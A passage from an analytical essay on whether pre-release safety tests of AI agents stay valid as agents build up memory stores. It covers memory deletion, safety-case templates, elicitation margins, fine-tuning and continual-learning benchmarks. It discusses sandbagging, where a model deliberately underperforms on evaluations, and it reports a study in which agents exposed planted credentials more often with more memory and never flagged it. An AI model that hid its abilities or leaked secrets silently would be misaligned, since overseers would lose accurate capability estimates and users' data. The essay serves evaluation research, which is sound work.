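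Deleting everything in the store restores the system that the testers examined, and a developer who has kept the original weights can do the same for a model whose weights have changed. In both cases, the customer loses all the useful learning. The advantage of a store should be that people can remove one harmful item and keep the rest.

Removing information from an agent's memory is harder than deleting a document, because agents write new memories from old ones. In one run described in *Forget the Lineage* (2026), a model wrote 967 memories from 2,795 turns of conversation. Deleting an original message leaves the memories derived from it in place.

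Zhao, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *MEMOREPAIR*, measured the effect in six existing memory systems. They deleted or corrected a source, or made it obsolete by changing a tool. Between 69.8% and 94.3% of the affected items, including summaries, saved outputs and skills, remained available for use. The researchers' method reduced this figure to zero by withdrawing every affected item before attempting repairs, but it needs a complete record of what each item came from. It also removes a lot of useful material. After deletions, only 22.4% of the items eligible for repair returned to use on one benchmark, and 5.1% on another.

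Personal facts can survive deletion even when nobody has copied them, because someone can infer them from other entries. In *MemCut* (2026), researchers deleted the entries that disclosed certain facts and could still recover 85–99% of those facts from what was left. Skills may be easier or harder to remove, but there is little research on this. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) surveyed a pool of 683 papers and found little evidence on repairing derived items or on testing agents once they resume learning.

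### What reading can reveal

A developer who can read an agent's notes may still not be able to predict what the agent will do with them. Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Remembering More, Risking More*, tested agents on two platforms that keep memory in plain text files. They planted fake credentials in the agents' working environment and gave the agents 20 ordinary developer tasks that involved following a workflow note the agent had written earlier. They varied the amount of harmless, unrelated history in memory from none to 20,000 tokens.

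In all seven combinations of model and platform, the agents exposed the credentials more often when they had more history, and none of them flagged the problem. A person reading the added history would have found only routine notes about configurations and services.

The researchers used the same tasks at every stage because a simple trend over time can mislead. When they ran an email agent with memory through an Enron employee's mailbox, its violations increased as the months passed. Violations by an agent without memory also increased, because the emails became more sensitive as the company approached collapse.

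The experiment measured unsafe behaviour, but a reader of the notes would have similar difficulty judging skills. One note might explain how to interpret network logs, and another might contain a script for automating logins. Each is harmless on its own, but the reader would have to predict whether the model could combine them in an attack. The most direct way to find out is to run the test with the notes in place.

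Reading the stores can still help testers decide which ones to test. For example, testers have good reason to repeat a hacking evaluation if a store holds a collection of exploit scripts, but little reason if it is full of table names. But the model's developer may not be able to read the store, since tools such as Anthropic's keep the files on the customer's systems.

In *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, a later post in their series, Subramani, Arike and colleagues worry less about memory stores than about changing weights. They doubt that testers can reproduce months of real memory before release, because notes build on one another in long causal chains. But they are cautiously optimistic that tests without such memory will be informative enough if agents learn through text and there is a limit to how far they can move from the tested system.

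A fixed model with unchanged tools can do only what some text in its input could have led it to do on the day of the test, but testers do not know where that limit lies. An agent is easier to inspect and repair when its notes can be read and deleted, but a test with an empty store is still not valid for an agent with a full one.

### Objections and replies

One objection Pacchiardi and colleagues consider is that thorough testing before release was already impossible, because users can always build new agents around a model. They agree that evaluators need better methods for this, but reply that such agents also learn in context and may have stores of their own, so following trajectories would be part of the solution. Their case is stronger than this reply suggests, because evaluators have an obvious occasion to test a new agent but no such occasion as a store grows.

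Pacchiardi and colleagues expect existing filters that check a system's output, which others might trust as a safeguard, to miss some new capabilities or detect them too late. They would still keep these filters for clearly harmful content. Filters would be especially weak for the agent in the opening case, whose legitimate work already involves finding and exploiting security faults.

Researchers who study traditional online learning can test a system after each step, because the system learns a sequence of well-defined tasks. Pacchiardi and colleagues argue that when a general-purpose system learns separately for each user, there are far too many tasks and copies to test. This argument is less convincing when all users share one central store, because the developer then has a single agent to test and could test it at regular intervals.

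Evaluators might also reply that they already explore what a system could become, through fine-tuning, attempts to provoke bad behaviour, and other elicitation. Pacchiardi and colleagues accept that the aim is similar, but object that current practice ignores information about each deployment. This criticism is fair when an agent's gains depend on a customer's own systems, which testers cannot know in advance. It is weaker for general skill at finding security faults. If testers had fine-tuned the company's agent before release and reached 60%, they would already have known that the model could reach its later score of 55%.

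## The view that thorough testing with a safety margin covers later learning

Many evaluators would generalize from the fine-tuning example and treat an experience library as one more post-training enhancement, like a better prompt or a web browser. They already allow for such enhancements with a safety margin. Testers elicit the strongest performance they can, fine-tune the model on the dangerous task, and accept ordinary safeguards only if the score still falls well below the danger level. The gap between the score and that level is the margin, which has to cover later improvement from any source.

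Classing memory this way has precedent. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) reviews techniques for improving finished models. Its category of agents covers systems that read and write to memory and can learn from their mistakes, such as Reflexion and Voyager.

In the opening case, the margin was 10 points and the store added 15. A defender of this view would say that the method is sound but the company tested too lightly or kept too small a margin. The disagreement is therefore about whether testers could have known before release how large the margin had to be.

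### An inability argument for cyberattacks

The most detailed version of the argument comes from Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the risk from a system is acceptable. Nuclear and aviation engineers already use them. The template covers the simplest kind of case for AI, an inability argument, which holds that the model could not cause the harm even without any safeguards. It descends from a general claim to a test result:

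1. The model poses no unacceptable cyber risk.
2. It cannot help with even the easiest dangerous attacks. For example, it cannot raise a technical non-expert to the level of a "cybersecurity apprentice" at finding or exploiting vulnerabilities in critical national infrastructure.
3. A set of capture-the-flag exercises, in which the solver has to find a string hidden in a computer system, is a good stand-in for that skill. The pass mark reflects how people at each level of skill perform.
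4. The model scores below the pass mark.
5. The testers got as much out of the model as the threat requires.

Later learning bears mainly on the fifth claim. Goemans and colleagues recognise two ways it could be false. Testers might not try hard enough, which they call prosaic underelicitation, or the model might deliberately do badly, known as sandbagging. For threats from sophisticated attackers, Goemans and colleagues want testers to keep improving prompts, tools, scaffolding and fine-tuning until returns diminish and no known technique would predictably bring a large improvement. They also want testers to watch public leaderboards to see what others are adding to similar models.

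Fine-tuning helps show that the testers made a serious effort, since training on worked examples can greatly improve a model's performance. It also makes sandbagging less likely, because a model hiding its abilities would need a sudden and significant jump in capability to resist the training.

Goemans and colleagues list several ways in which this evidence could mislead. A hostile state might train the model on a private collection of vulnerabilities the testers have never seen. The model might fail to learn from the testers' worked examples because they suit it badly, even though it could succeed with its own strategy. The training might also not carry over to new tasks. They propose conservative thresholds to address private data and improvements that other developers keep secret, so the margin has to cover whatever elicitation misses.

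An experience library makes the mismatch between examples and model more worrying. An agent that works by trial and error for six months has many chances to find a strategy that suits it, and it can write it down. The testers' examples contain only strategies that the testers, or whoever supplied the examples, already knew.

The template also contains three claims that Goemans and colleagues leave as assumptions, without evidence:

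- Conventional and novel attacks together make up all possible attacks. This is true by definition.
- Testers who have justified their choice of tasks and their pass marks have covered everything that matters about the tasks.
- Prosaic underelicitation and sandbagging are the only important sources of underelicitation.

The last assumption is doubtful for an agent that keeps a store. In the opening case, even if the testers had worked hard and the model had hidden nothing, the score would still have underestimated what the agent could do in month six. One could stretch "prosaic underelicitation" to include testing with an empty store, but then the evidence for the fifth claim should include a test with a full store, which the template does not require.

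The template relies on monitoring after release, a procedure for revising the safety case, and an emergency plan for taking the system offline to deal with attacks that nobody foresaw. Goemans and colleagues give a change in the threat landscape as an example of a reason to revise. A developer could add growth in an agent's store as another reason, but would then be conceding that the test before release had not settled the matter.

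### Which failures testers correct

The template refers developers to METR's (2024) guidelines on elicitation. Testers following them improve the agent on practice tasks, run it on separate test tasks, and then sort the remaining failures into three types.

| Type of failure | Example | What testers do |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious | The agent submits an answer without checking it, although it has plenty of budget left | Fix the problem, or count the run as a success |
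| Tradeoff | The agent checks each step so carefully that it runs out of budget | Fix it as if it were spurious, or work on it only with the practice tasks |
| Real | The agent misunderstands a difficult technical concept | Try to fix it with the practice tasks, then leave any failures that remain |

A failure caused by missing knowledge can be of the first type or the last. It is spurious if one piece of text in the prompt, such as an explanation of how the tools work, could supply that knowledge for every task. If the agent lacks facts, hints or advice specific to a particular task, the failure is real, and the testers leave it in the score.

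This division matters because an experience library collects many such specific hints. The library's general strategies resemble advice that testers would add to the prompt anyway. But testers following these guidelines would record most of its facts and procedures as knowledge the agent lacks, and would count those gaps against the agent's ability. METR described the guidelines as reasoned guesses and had not yet run a full evaluation with them.

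The guidelines hold testers responsible for the margin. Testers must declare that they don't expect another team to improve much on their score, and that their projection of the agent's later capabilities will not turn out significantly too low. METR suggests checking the projection afterwards against the agent's actual performance. If the check included the agent's store, testers would learn how much the margin had failed to cover, but only after release.

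### Early estimates of the margin

To choose a margin, testers need to know roughly how much a finished model can still improve. Two early estimates, from 2023 and 2024, are now mainly of historical interest because they used models several generations old. The estimates still show what evaluators had in mind when they proposed margins, and what they had not measured.

Davidson and colleagues wanted to compare techniques that improve different abilities, so they converted each improvement into training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model. Their unit is the compute-equivalent gain:

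compute-equivalent gain = C′ ÷ C

C is the compute used to train the model that receives the enhancement, and C′ is the compute needed to train a model that performs equally well without it. In one of their examples, a small model proposed 100 solutions to each mathematical word problem, and a second model, trained to recognise correct solutions, chose among them. Together they did better than a model trained with about 26 times as much compute, so the gain was more than 26.

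Most of the enhancements that Davidson and colleagues surveyed had a gain above 5, and some were above 20. Prompting a model to reason step by step gave a gain of more than 9 on many benchmarks. Fine-tuning for an enhancement typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. All these figures came from papers by other researchers, who may have chosen benchmarks that favored their methods. Davidson and colleagues used data from newer models to recalculate the gain from step-by-step reasoning and got a smaller figure.

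The measure also cannot be calculated for the systems most like an experience library. A language model without scaffolding cannot play Minecraft at all, however much compute went into its training, so no C′ matches Voyager's performance. Davidson and colleagues could calculate a gain for one agent, LATS, because it wrote short programs that an ordinary model could also attempt. LATS tries many possible actions and reflects on its failures. LATS with GPT-3.5 outperformed GPT-4 with basic prompts, a gain of more than 10, but it needed about 80 times as much compute to run.

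From these results, Davidson and colleagues concluded that a measured score should count as a lower bound, and that developers could apply protective measures while scores are still some way below the danger level. They suspected that combining enhancements brings diminishing returns, but left open whether the total gain has a ceiling. In *Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements*, Eli and Joel tried to extend the work to future improvements and warned that their forecasts contained a lot of guesswork.

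METR (2024) measured the effect of enhancements on 195 tasks that included programming, repairing servers and answering difficult questions. GPT-4 succeeded on 5% of them after its main training and on 30% after OpenAI's post-training, which taught it to follow instructions, among other things. METR then improved the prompts and tools, and trained another copy of the model on 8,947 human ratings to choose the best of eight possible actions at each step. These changes raised the success rate to 38%, but the increase was not statistically significant.

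METR took this as tentative evidence that a model competently fine-tuned to work as an agent is hard to make much more capable, and therefore much more dangerous. METR still expected substantial room for improvement, because it had tried only some of the known techniques and had limited access to the model.

Suppose the imaginary company had used METR's figure of 8 points as its allowance for later improvement. Adding this to its test result gives 48%, which is below the danger level of 50%, so the company would still have released the agent. METR's figure was not an estimate of what experience adds. METR left out designs such as Reflexion because they need several submissions with feedback on each, which its tasks did not allow.

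### More recent comparisons

Later work has supported METR's finding about scaffolding. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) tested whether the companies' own coding agents get more out of their models than METR's general-purpose scaffolds do. It compared time horizons. An agent's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes on tasks that the agent has a 50% chance of completing. With Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Code had a longer time horizon than METR's scaffold in 50.7% of statistical resamples. With GPT-5, Codex did in 14.5%. Neither difference was significant, and giving Claude Code four times the budget barely changed its result.

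For general software tasks, then, testers with a competent scaffold may need only a small allowance for better scaffolds. Some specialised tasks need a larger allowance, as the Naptime project showed. METR compared ways of running a model on a task, so its results provide little evidence about what an agent gains by carrying notes from one task to the next.

### Whether a decision needs an upper bound

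The main objection to relying on a margin is that tests give only lower bounds on capabilities, as Barnett and Thiergart point out. They add that developers can infer from such a bound that they should protect against more than they have seen, but not how much more. They also doubt that safety margins give reliable warning, because an improvement in elicitation could raise the capabilities meant to serve as an early sign at the same time as the dangerous ones.

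Evaluators can accept that no test yields a strict upper bound on an agent's capability and still defend the margin, because a release decision needs only a low enough probability of disaster. In an example protocol from METR (2024), the developer decides what probability of catastrophe is acceptable and estimates how likely an agent with a given score is to cause one. The developer then adjusts the measured score for expected improvements, such as several months of further elicitation, and compares the result with the score at which the risk becomes unacceptable. METR's example of a tolerable risk is less than 1% over a developer's lifetime of operation, which might mean less than 0.1% for the next few increases in scale.

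METR reasoned similarly in its evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. Based on an aggressive extrapolation of the time horizon over the next six months, it judged that further development would pose low risk for the threats it had considered. It could not rule out a break in the trend, for example from a breakthrough in algorithms.

A safety margin is a good answer to the demand for certainty. If an agent scores 5% and the danger level is 50%, the lack of a strict upper bound should not be very worrying. But the decision then depends on the size of the adjustment, and the adjustment for experience was not based on any measurement. The rough estimates that METR suggested using came from its own 2024 experiment.

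Limited testing time makes the problem harder. METR designed its protocol for a small team working for about a month. Barnett and Thiergart accept that tests could in principle rule out misuse if evaluators are better than attackers at finding dangerous abilities. In a month, evaluators may well find more than an amateur attacker would, but it is less clear that they can find everything an agent will learn from six months of daily work on a customer's systems.

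A developer could choose a very large margin, but it would then place strict safeguards on some agents that don't need them. The company would have been safe if it had required strict safeguards for every agent scoring 35% or more, but it would also have imposed them on agents that score 36% and never learn anything dangerous. Fine-tuning might reduce this problem, because it could show directly how capable a particular model can become.

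### Whether fine-tuning sets a ceiling

One can reasonably argue that thorough testing with a safety margin covers later learning. Training changes the model itself, whereas notes can only steer it through its input. Testers can also train on expert solutions better than anything the agent would discover alone. If training teaches the model everything that notes could have taught it, the fine-tuned model will score at least as high as the original model later does with its store of notes.

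*Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues, 2026) provides a way to check the argument. The researchers gave the same small model, Qwen3.5-9B, a series of related tasks and let it learn in context, in its weights, in both, or not at all. The 109 tasks were spread across four environments: a software project, a set of simulated apps, a simulated science laboratory and a financial database. Each environment's tasks came in five different orders.

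The model made 16 parallel attempts at each task, and only these first attempts counted towards its score. It then learned from the attempts and their results, and made further attempts for practice, before moving to the next task. Any improvement in the score therefore came from what it had learned on earlier tasks.

For learning in context, the software placed up to about 76,000 tokens of raw records of past attempts in the model's input, without distilling them into notes. The most successful version kept one successful attempt per task and stopped adding records when the space was full. For learning in weights, the researchers used reinforcement learning to train a small set of additional weights, which made the model more likely to repeat actions from attempts that scored above average. The table gives the average success rates.

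| What could change | Software project | Simulated apps | Science laboratory | Financial database | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 13.4% | 57.7% | 15.6% | 28.5% | 28.8% |
| Weights only | 21.8% | 61.3% | 31.8% | 33.1% | 37.0% |
| Context only | 33.4% | 78.2% | 53.2% | 32.7% | 49.4% |
| Both | 37.6% | 74.5% | 58.1% | 36.3% | 51.6% |

Testers who took the trained model's score of 37.0% as the most the model could do would have underestimated the agent that learned in context by 12.4 points, even though that agent's weights never changed. The trained model scored higher only on the financial database, and only slightly.

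The gains from the two kinds of learning also added up only partly. Training alone added 8.2 points and context alone added 20.6, but together they added 22.8, not the 28.8 expected if they were independent. Adding training to the best context method brought 2.2 points, which is small compared with the variation between task orders, and it lowered the score on the simulated apps. But reinforcement learning raised the overall mean with all four context methods that Mirtaheri and colleagues tried, by as much as 6.3 points. The other kind of training they tested, in which the model learns from a copy of itself that has seen extra information, gave mixed results.

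For testers, the more important result is that experience still helped after training. Giving the trained model a record of its experience raised its mean by 14.6 points, from 37.0% to 51.6%.

The researchers' logs contain a possible explanation for why the methods complement each other. When its input included past attempts, the model spent less time looking up things it had already seen, but on the database tasks it increasingly submitted answers without running a single test query. Reinforcement learning restored much of this checking but not the unnecessary searches. The researchers say they have not shown that these changes caused the better scores.

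Researchers also tested agents that had learned in both ways after removing either their trained weights or their stored records. The complete agent did best in all eight comparisons. With one of the context methods, it solved 43.8% of the software tasks, compared with 32.1% without its records and 23.6% without its training. The agents had already seen these tasks, and each had learned from only one task order, so some of the difference may be memorisation.

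The study is weaker evidence against fine-tuning as testers would use it. Its model trained only on its own attempts at 21 to 44 tasks per environment, with no expert solutions. Testers preparing a cyber evaluation could use far more data, including worked examples of attacks, and might raise the score well above what an experience library could achieve. The study also used one small model and harmless tasks. It shows that a fine-tuned model's score is not necessarily an upper limit on later performance, but it doesn't establish how often a serious fine-tuning effort would produce such a limit.

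The study gave training an advantage, though, by letting the model train in the same environment where it would later work. Testers usually can't do that before release because they don't have the customer's software or data. Barnett and Thiergart point out a similar limit for new kinds of attack. Fine-tuning can bring out skill with known vulnerabilities, but testers can't train a model on examples of a vulnerability that nobody has found.

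For the agent in the opening case, fine-tuning would therefore be the best guide to skills that experts could already demonstrate, such as exploiting common faults, but a poor guide to what the agent might learn from unfamiliar systems. To measure how much experience adds after training, testers have to fine-tune the model, let it fill an experience store, and then run the test again.

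## The view that accumulated experience adds little

The dispute over safety margins matters only if experience improves an agent by more than the margin allows, and a sceptic can reasonably doubt that it usually does. In experiments, agents achieve a small part of the improvement available to them. Their notes go out of date, or the model does not receive them when they would help. New models are released so quickly that an agent may be obsolete before its store of experience has added much. If all this is right, a modest margin would cover later learning, and evaluators could safely test an agent with an empty store.

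Most of the evidence comes from researchers who were studying how well agents learn. They were not studying safety tests, so the sceptic has to infer what their results imply about those tests.

### A benchmark designed to reward experience

Asawa and colleagues designed Continual Learning Bench, released in June 2026, so that experience should help. Each of its six tasks is a series of problems with a shared hidden structure, which an agent cannot know from its training but can discover by working on the problems. Two or three experts reviewed each task and checked, among other things, that an agent with memory should do better than one without.

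| Domain | The agent's work | What it can learn | Problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software engineering | Fix bugs in two open-source projects | Where the relevant code and tests are | 19 |
| Signal processing | Report which radio channels are occupied | The full set of transmitters, including silent ones | 90 |
| Disease forecasting | Estimate survival for 36 groups of patients from biased studies | Factors that predict survival in every study | 20 |
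| Databases | Answer questions about product reviews | The meaning of obscure tables and columns | 40 |
| Poker | Play against opponents with fixed strategies | Each opponent's weaknesses | 120 |
| Sales forecasting | Predict furniture sales in three cities | Growth rates and the effect of prices | 12 |

The researchers tested 12 combinations of model and memory method. They ran nearly every combination five times on each task with memory, varying the order of the problems where possible, and compared the results with a stateless run on the same problems. The simplest method, plain in-context learning, kept the whole history of earlier problems in the model's input. Others used a notepad that the model maintained, ACE's playbook, or Mem0, which extracted memories automatically and retrieved the ten most relevant. Two coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, worked through each task in one long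 conversation and summarised the earlier parts as it grew.

Plain in-context learning with Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest normalised gain, 25.4%, so even the best system missed about three-quarters of the improvement available to it. The same model with a notepad gained 18.2%. ACE with GPT-5.4 was the most expensive system, at $62.80 per full run, and gained 8.6%. Plain in-context learning with the small Gemini 3 Flash gained 16.4% for $7.60.

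Asawa and colleagues conclude that continual learning remains an open problem and that stored experience often hurts an agent's performance. They draw no conclusion about safety tests, but a sceptic would argue that if agents learn so little from tasks designed to reward memory, a customer's ordinary work should help them even less on a hacking test.

The advantage of plain history over dedicated memory is less secure than the headline result suggests. With GPT-5.4, Mem0 gained 20.2% and plain in-context learning gained 20.1%. In late November 2026, the leaderboard from Asawa and colleagues still listed the same 12 systems, with slightly revised figures. Plain in-context learning and Claude Code, both with Sonnet 4.6, shared the top gain of 24.1%, while ACE gained 7.7%. With GPT-5.4, Mem0 now led plain in-context learning by 22.4% to 18.9%.

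Plain in-context learning is also a way of learning from experience, so its success is not evidence that experience is useless. But it does not suit long deployments, because the full record of six months' work would not fit in the model's input. Among lasting stores, the kind that concerns evaluators, Mem0 had the best result, at a little over 20%.

Gains of this size may be small for the benchmark and still exceed a company's safety margin. The agent in the opening case had a normalised gain of 25%, or a quarter of the available improvement, which is almost the same as the best system's. It needed only 17% to use up the company's 10-point margin and reach the danger level. It would have scored 52% with Mem0's original gain of 20.2%, which is above that level, and 45% with ACE's 8.6%, which is below it. The benchmark does not show that gains on a hacking test would be this large.

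### Large gains on single tasks

The averages also hide big differences between tasks. Claude Code captured 65.1% of the available improvement in sales forecasting and 43.6% in the database task. Asawa and colleagues publish total rewards and gains for every task, so readers can calculate the other systems' normalised gains in the same way.

| Task | Plain history, Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Code, Sonnet 4.6 | Notepad, Sonnet 4.6 | Mem0, GPT-5.4 | ACE, GPT-5.4 |
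|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software engineering | 23% | 6% | 8% | 27% | 18% |
| Signal processing | 24% | 35% | 23% | 20% | 0% |
| Disease forecasting | 7% | −13% | 16% | −3% | 13% |
| Databases | 25% | 44% | 11% | 36% | 7% |
| Poker | 3% | 7% | −25% | −2% | 0% |
| Sales forecasting | 71% | 65% | 75% | 42% | 13% |
| Mean | 25.4% | 23.9% | 18.2% | 20.2% | 8.6% |

Sales forecasting accounts for nearly half of the top system's average. The paper describes Claude Code's gains on sales and databases as larger than those of any plain in-context system, but by these figures that is true only for databases.

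The notepad made Sonnet 4.6 worse at poker. Over 120 hands, it won 317 big blinds (the larger compulsory bet) when it started each hand with no memory of earlier ones, but only 115 when it kept notes.

For a safety test, the average gain over six domains matters less than the gain in the dangerous domain. A sceptic can reply that the largest gains came where later problems reused the same information. In sales forecasting, the agent received one shop's figures for the past year and had to predict sales at all three shops. An agent with memory could combine several years of data, while a stateless agent had to extrapolate from one year. Much of the gain may therefore have come from having more data, and little of that gain would carry over to a hacking test on unfamiliar software.

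### Keeping old knowledge and taking in new

Some tasks change partway through, for example when a new poker opponent sits down or someone reorganises the database. Asawa and colleagues use these changes to split the normalised gain into two parts:

normalised gain = stability + plasticity

The researchers measure stability on the first problem after each change, when the agent has only its earlier experience to rely on. They measure plasticity on the remaining problems, where the agent has already had some feedback under the new conditions. For each part, they multiply the average gain on those problems by their share of all problems, then divide by the room for improvement.

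Claude Code and most of the plain in-context systems gained mainly from plasticity. The notepad with Sonnet 4.6 had the most stability but adapted less well. ACE, and plain in-context learning with GPT-5.4, had almost no stability, which suggests that they benefited from repeated practice under the same conditions and lost much of that benefit when conditions changed.

However, the method limits how much stability it can measure. The database task changes only once, so stability can appear only on the 21st of its 40 questions. Even an agent that carried everything over perfectly would add only about 2.5 percentage points to its normalised gain on that task.

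The logs contain clearer examples of both weaknesses. In the sales task, one agent decided after a score of 0.945 that it had overestimated demand for king-size beds in New York, and forecast flat sales for the next five years. After a score of 0.936, it decided the opposite and forecast growth of about 16% a year. It let the latest result override everything it had learned about long-term demand. In the disease task, an agent had seen earlier studies that covered variables missing from the fifteenth study. It dismissed 28 of the 36 patient groups as belonging to another study and gave them all the same estimate, which earned almost no reward.

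### Notes that go out of date

The earlier example of stale notes, in which an agent scored 0.21 with memory and 0.31 without, comes from *TEPA* by Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026). They simulated an agent that had to choose a tool while a hidden rule determined which one worked. The agent attempted 160 tasks with each of 50 random seeds. An append-only memory, which never removes anything, helped while the rule stayed roughly the same. When the rule reversed, the agent kept retrieving its old successes, which led to the low score. An agent that withdrew entries once new evidence contradicted them scored 0.950.

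Zhou and colleagues also give a simple condition for when an append-only store does more harm than good:

ξη > b

Here ξ is the probability that the agent retrieves an outdated entry, η is the probability that it then follows that entry, and b is the benefit of the entries that are still correct. If an agent retrieves an outdated entry in half of its tasks and follows it four times out of five, the outdated entries lower its success rate by 40 percentage points. The store is worth keeping only if the correct entries raise the success rate by more than that.

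A test on changing user preferences gives this view better support. After the preferences fully reversed, an agent that only added entries to its memory succeeded 13.8% of the time, while an agent without memory succeeded 83.7% of the time. The researchers' most careful system, which tested new entries before relying on them, recovered the lost performance, but over the whole test it did no better than the agent without memory, within statistical error.

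However, fixed rules made the decisions in these simulations, and language models may cope better. *When Does a Memory Descendant Need Repair?* (2026) reports a milder effect. Accuracy was 90.7% when a fact in memory was corrected but an old conclusion drawn from it remained, and 99.6% when the conclusion was removed too. The quality of the model that maintains the store also matters. In one system in *StaleBench* (2026), accuracy was 80.7% when a small model decided which entries to rewrite or delete, and 98.0% when GLM-4.6, a larger model, did.

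Outdated notes are especially harmful when an agent acts on them without checking. In an example from *When Nothing Announces the Change* (2026), an agent recalls how it made an earlier payment, skips looking up the recipient, and sends the money to a stranger.

Such errors make a store less useful in a changing workplace, but they are weaker evidence of how the agent would do if a safety test were repeated. If a customer renames a table, the agent's note about it becomes worthless, but its notes on how buffer overflows work remain correct. The original hacking test's environment may not have changed. An agent could therefore become less reliable in its daily work and still score higher on the test.

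### Notes that never help

A correct and current note is useful only if the agent saves it in a usable form and reads it at the right time. In *Continual-ARC*, Lenton, Arif and Mahmood (2026) tested this with puzzles in which the solver has to infer the rule that turns one grid of cells into another from a few examples. Each of 25 puzzles appeared eight times, often after a long gap and always with a new input, so the agent could solve it every time with a stored rule but not with a stored answer.

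Each wrong answer and each example the agent requested used one unit of its budget. A puzzle it failed to solve counted as the full budget of 16 units. The researchers compared the number of units it used with the number the same agent used when they erased its memory before every puzzle. At the end, they froze the store and tested the agent on 100 new inputs for familiar puzzles and 100 puzzles it had never seen.

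With standard settings, an agent framework called prime-agent running on GLM-5.3 Flash saved 12% of its spending on familiar puzzles, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero, and nothing on new ones. The framework's agent had tools, notes and automatic revision, but a crude program that only stored the examples and showed them to the model again saved more, at 44% on familiar puzzles.

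Poor retrieval was one cause. According to Lorica, the experiment included the framework mentioned earlier that retrieved the right rule on only 40 of 154 occasions. Good retrieval was not enough either. *Told what to keep, they keep it* (2026), a blog post written by an AI agent, reports that another framework, hermes-agent running on GPT-6 Luna, loaded its stored skills almost every time a puzzle returned but saved nothing by doing so, because the skills contained only general advice.

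The results changed when the researchers told the agents what to store. Expert instructions told them to write one program for each puzzle, check it against the examples, and reuse it. With these instructions, prime-agent with GLM-5.3 Flash saved 74% on familiar puzzles and 7% on new ones, though the 7% was still not distinguishable from zero. By contrast, a smaller model whose weights the researchers trained to imitate GLM-5.3 Flash saved 57% on familiar puzzles and 29% on new ones.

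Lenton and colleagues present this as a weakness of current agent frameworks in unfamiliar domains. For a sceptic about safety tests, the lack of improvement on new puzzles is the more useful result, since a hacking evaluation would normally contain tasks the agent has not seen. The small saving on familiar puzzles is weaker support, because the saving became large with one set of instructions, of a kind any customer can write. An evaluator who filled a store using a framework's default settings could therefore miss a gain that a more careful user would get, which is an elicitation gap in the use of memory.

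Adding skills can even make an agent worse at tasks it could already do. Salesforce Research's *EvoHarnessBench* measured how agents performed on earlier tasks as developers gave them more tools, skills and specialist sub-agents. In the worst case, a measure of performance on those tasks fell by 34.7%, although the model's weights hadn't changed. Because developers supplied the additions, the result is only indirect evidence about skills that an agent writes for itself.

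### A developer's experience with past transcripts

Practitioners have also reported disappointing results. In *Agentics*, theahura (2026) describes months of software development in which agents could search the transcripts of their earlier sessions. The developer, whose company had built a product around this idea, was surprised to find no performance benefit and suspected that the searches made the agents slightly worse.

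The developer's explanation is that the agents had already saved the useful information elsewhere. They wrote detailed messages with every code change, kept the documentation up to date, and consulted both before starting new work. The transcripts mostly added discarded ideas and scratch work. In thousands of sessions, theahura never saw an agent remove information that was no longer useful from its own context.

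The company also has agents review each week's work and propose changes to their shared skills. Staff accept fewer than 20% of the proposals. The developer infers that the rest would have made the agents worse, but staff may also reject a change because it is unnecessary or does not fit what they want.

This is one company's account, without published measurements, from someone who sells agent tools. Documentation and change notes that agents write from their own work and read again later are themselves an experience library. The company therefore found only that a second, messier library added nothing to a good one. It did not compare its agents with agents that had neither.

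Other developers disagree about the value of raw records. In *The bitter lesson for agent memory*, Kumar (2026) reports that agents searching their own event logs matched or beat specialised systems on the major memory benchmarks, and that dreaming added nothing to those logs when the model was strong. Kumar's company, Hatchery, also has a commercial interest in the subject. The result is consistent with the finding from Continual Learning Bench that elaborate memory systems may add little benefit, but it implies that a good model can use raw records.

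### New models may matter more than full stores

The sceptic's last argument is that even if an experience library adds something, the next model may add far more. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report for METR that time horizons on its largely software-based tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, they grow about threefold in six months and tenfold in a year.

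Progress may also be speeding up. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026) examined internal evidence from the company. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

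By month six, the customer in the opening case could probably replace the agent with a much more capable one that had passed through its own tests before release. The old test result would only have to remain accurate until the replacement. Evaluators with limited time might also do more good by testing the new model than by retesting the old one with a full store. METR's two reports measure progress in models, not the effect of experience libraries, and they do not make this comparison.

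Comparing the gains from stored experience with those from model progress requires a common unit, such as an agent's time horizon. A store that doubled the time horizon would equal 3.6 months of model progress, and one that lengthened it by a quarter would equal about five weeks. The experiments on stored experience measure success rates, rewards and savings rather than time horizons, so they do not show which estimate is closer to the actual effect.

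Even a small effect could matter, because a safety threshold does not move when a better model appears. The company's agent crossed the 50% threshold in month six regardless of what its competitors had released. With rapid turnover, a new model that scores well above 50% in its own tests could receive strict safeguards while the old agent, now at 55%, still has ordinary ones. Someone who wanted help with an attack might then prefer the old agent. The argument is also weaker if customers keep using old models because they are cheaper or already built into their systems, or if they transfer the old experience store to the new model.

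### Short sequences and older models

The tasks in Continual Learning Bench contain 12 to 120 problems, and Continual-ARC's main stream contains 200. Asawa and colleagues acknowledge that their sequences are shorter than the longest deployments practitioners may care about. An agent that works every day for six months could meet thousands of problems, which would give it more chances to find and test useful procedures but also more time to collect stale notes. The short experiments therefore do not show whether the gain would keep growing.

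The turnover argument relies on rapid progress, but that progress also weakens the sceptic's best evidence. The leading systems on Continual Learning Bench used Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, released in February and March 2026, and the public leaderboard had no newer models by late November. At METR's rate, time horizons would have grown more than fivefold in the nine months after GPT-5.4 appeared. Models may also have become better at learning from experience. Ou reports in *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans* that Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 were the first models to improve substantially over ten playthroughs of a board game.

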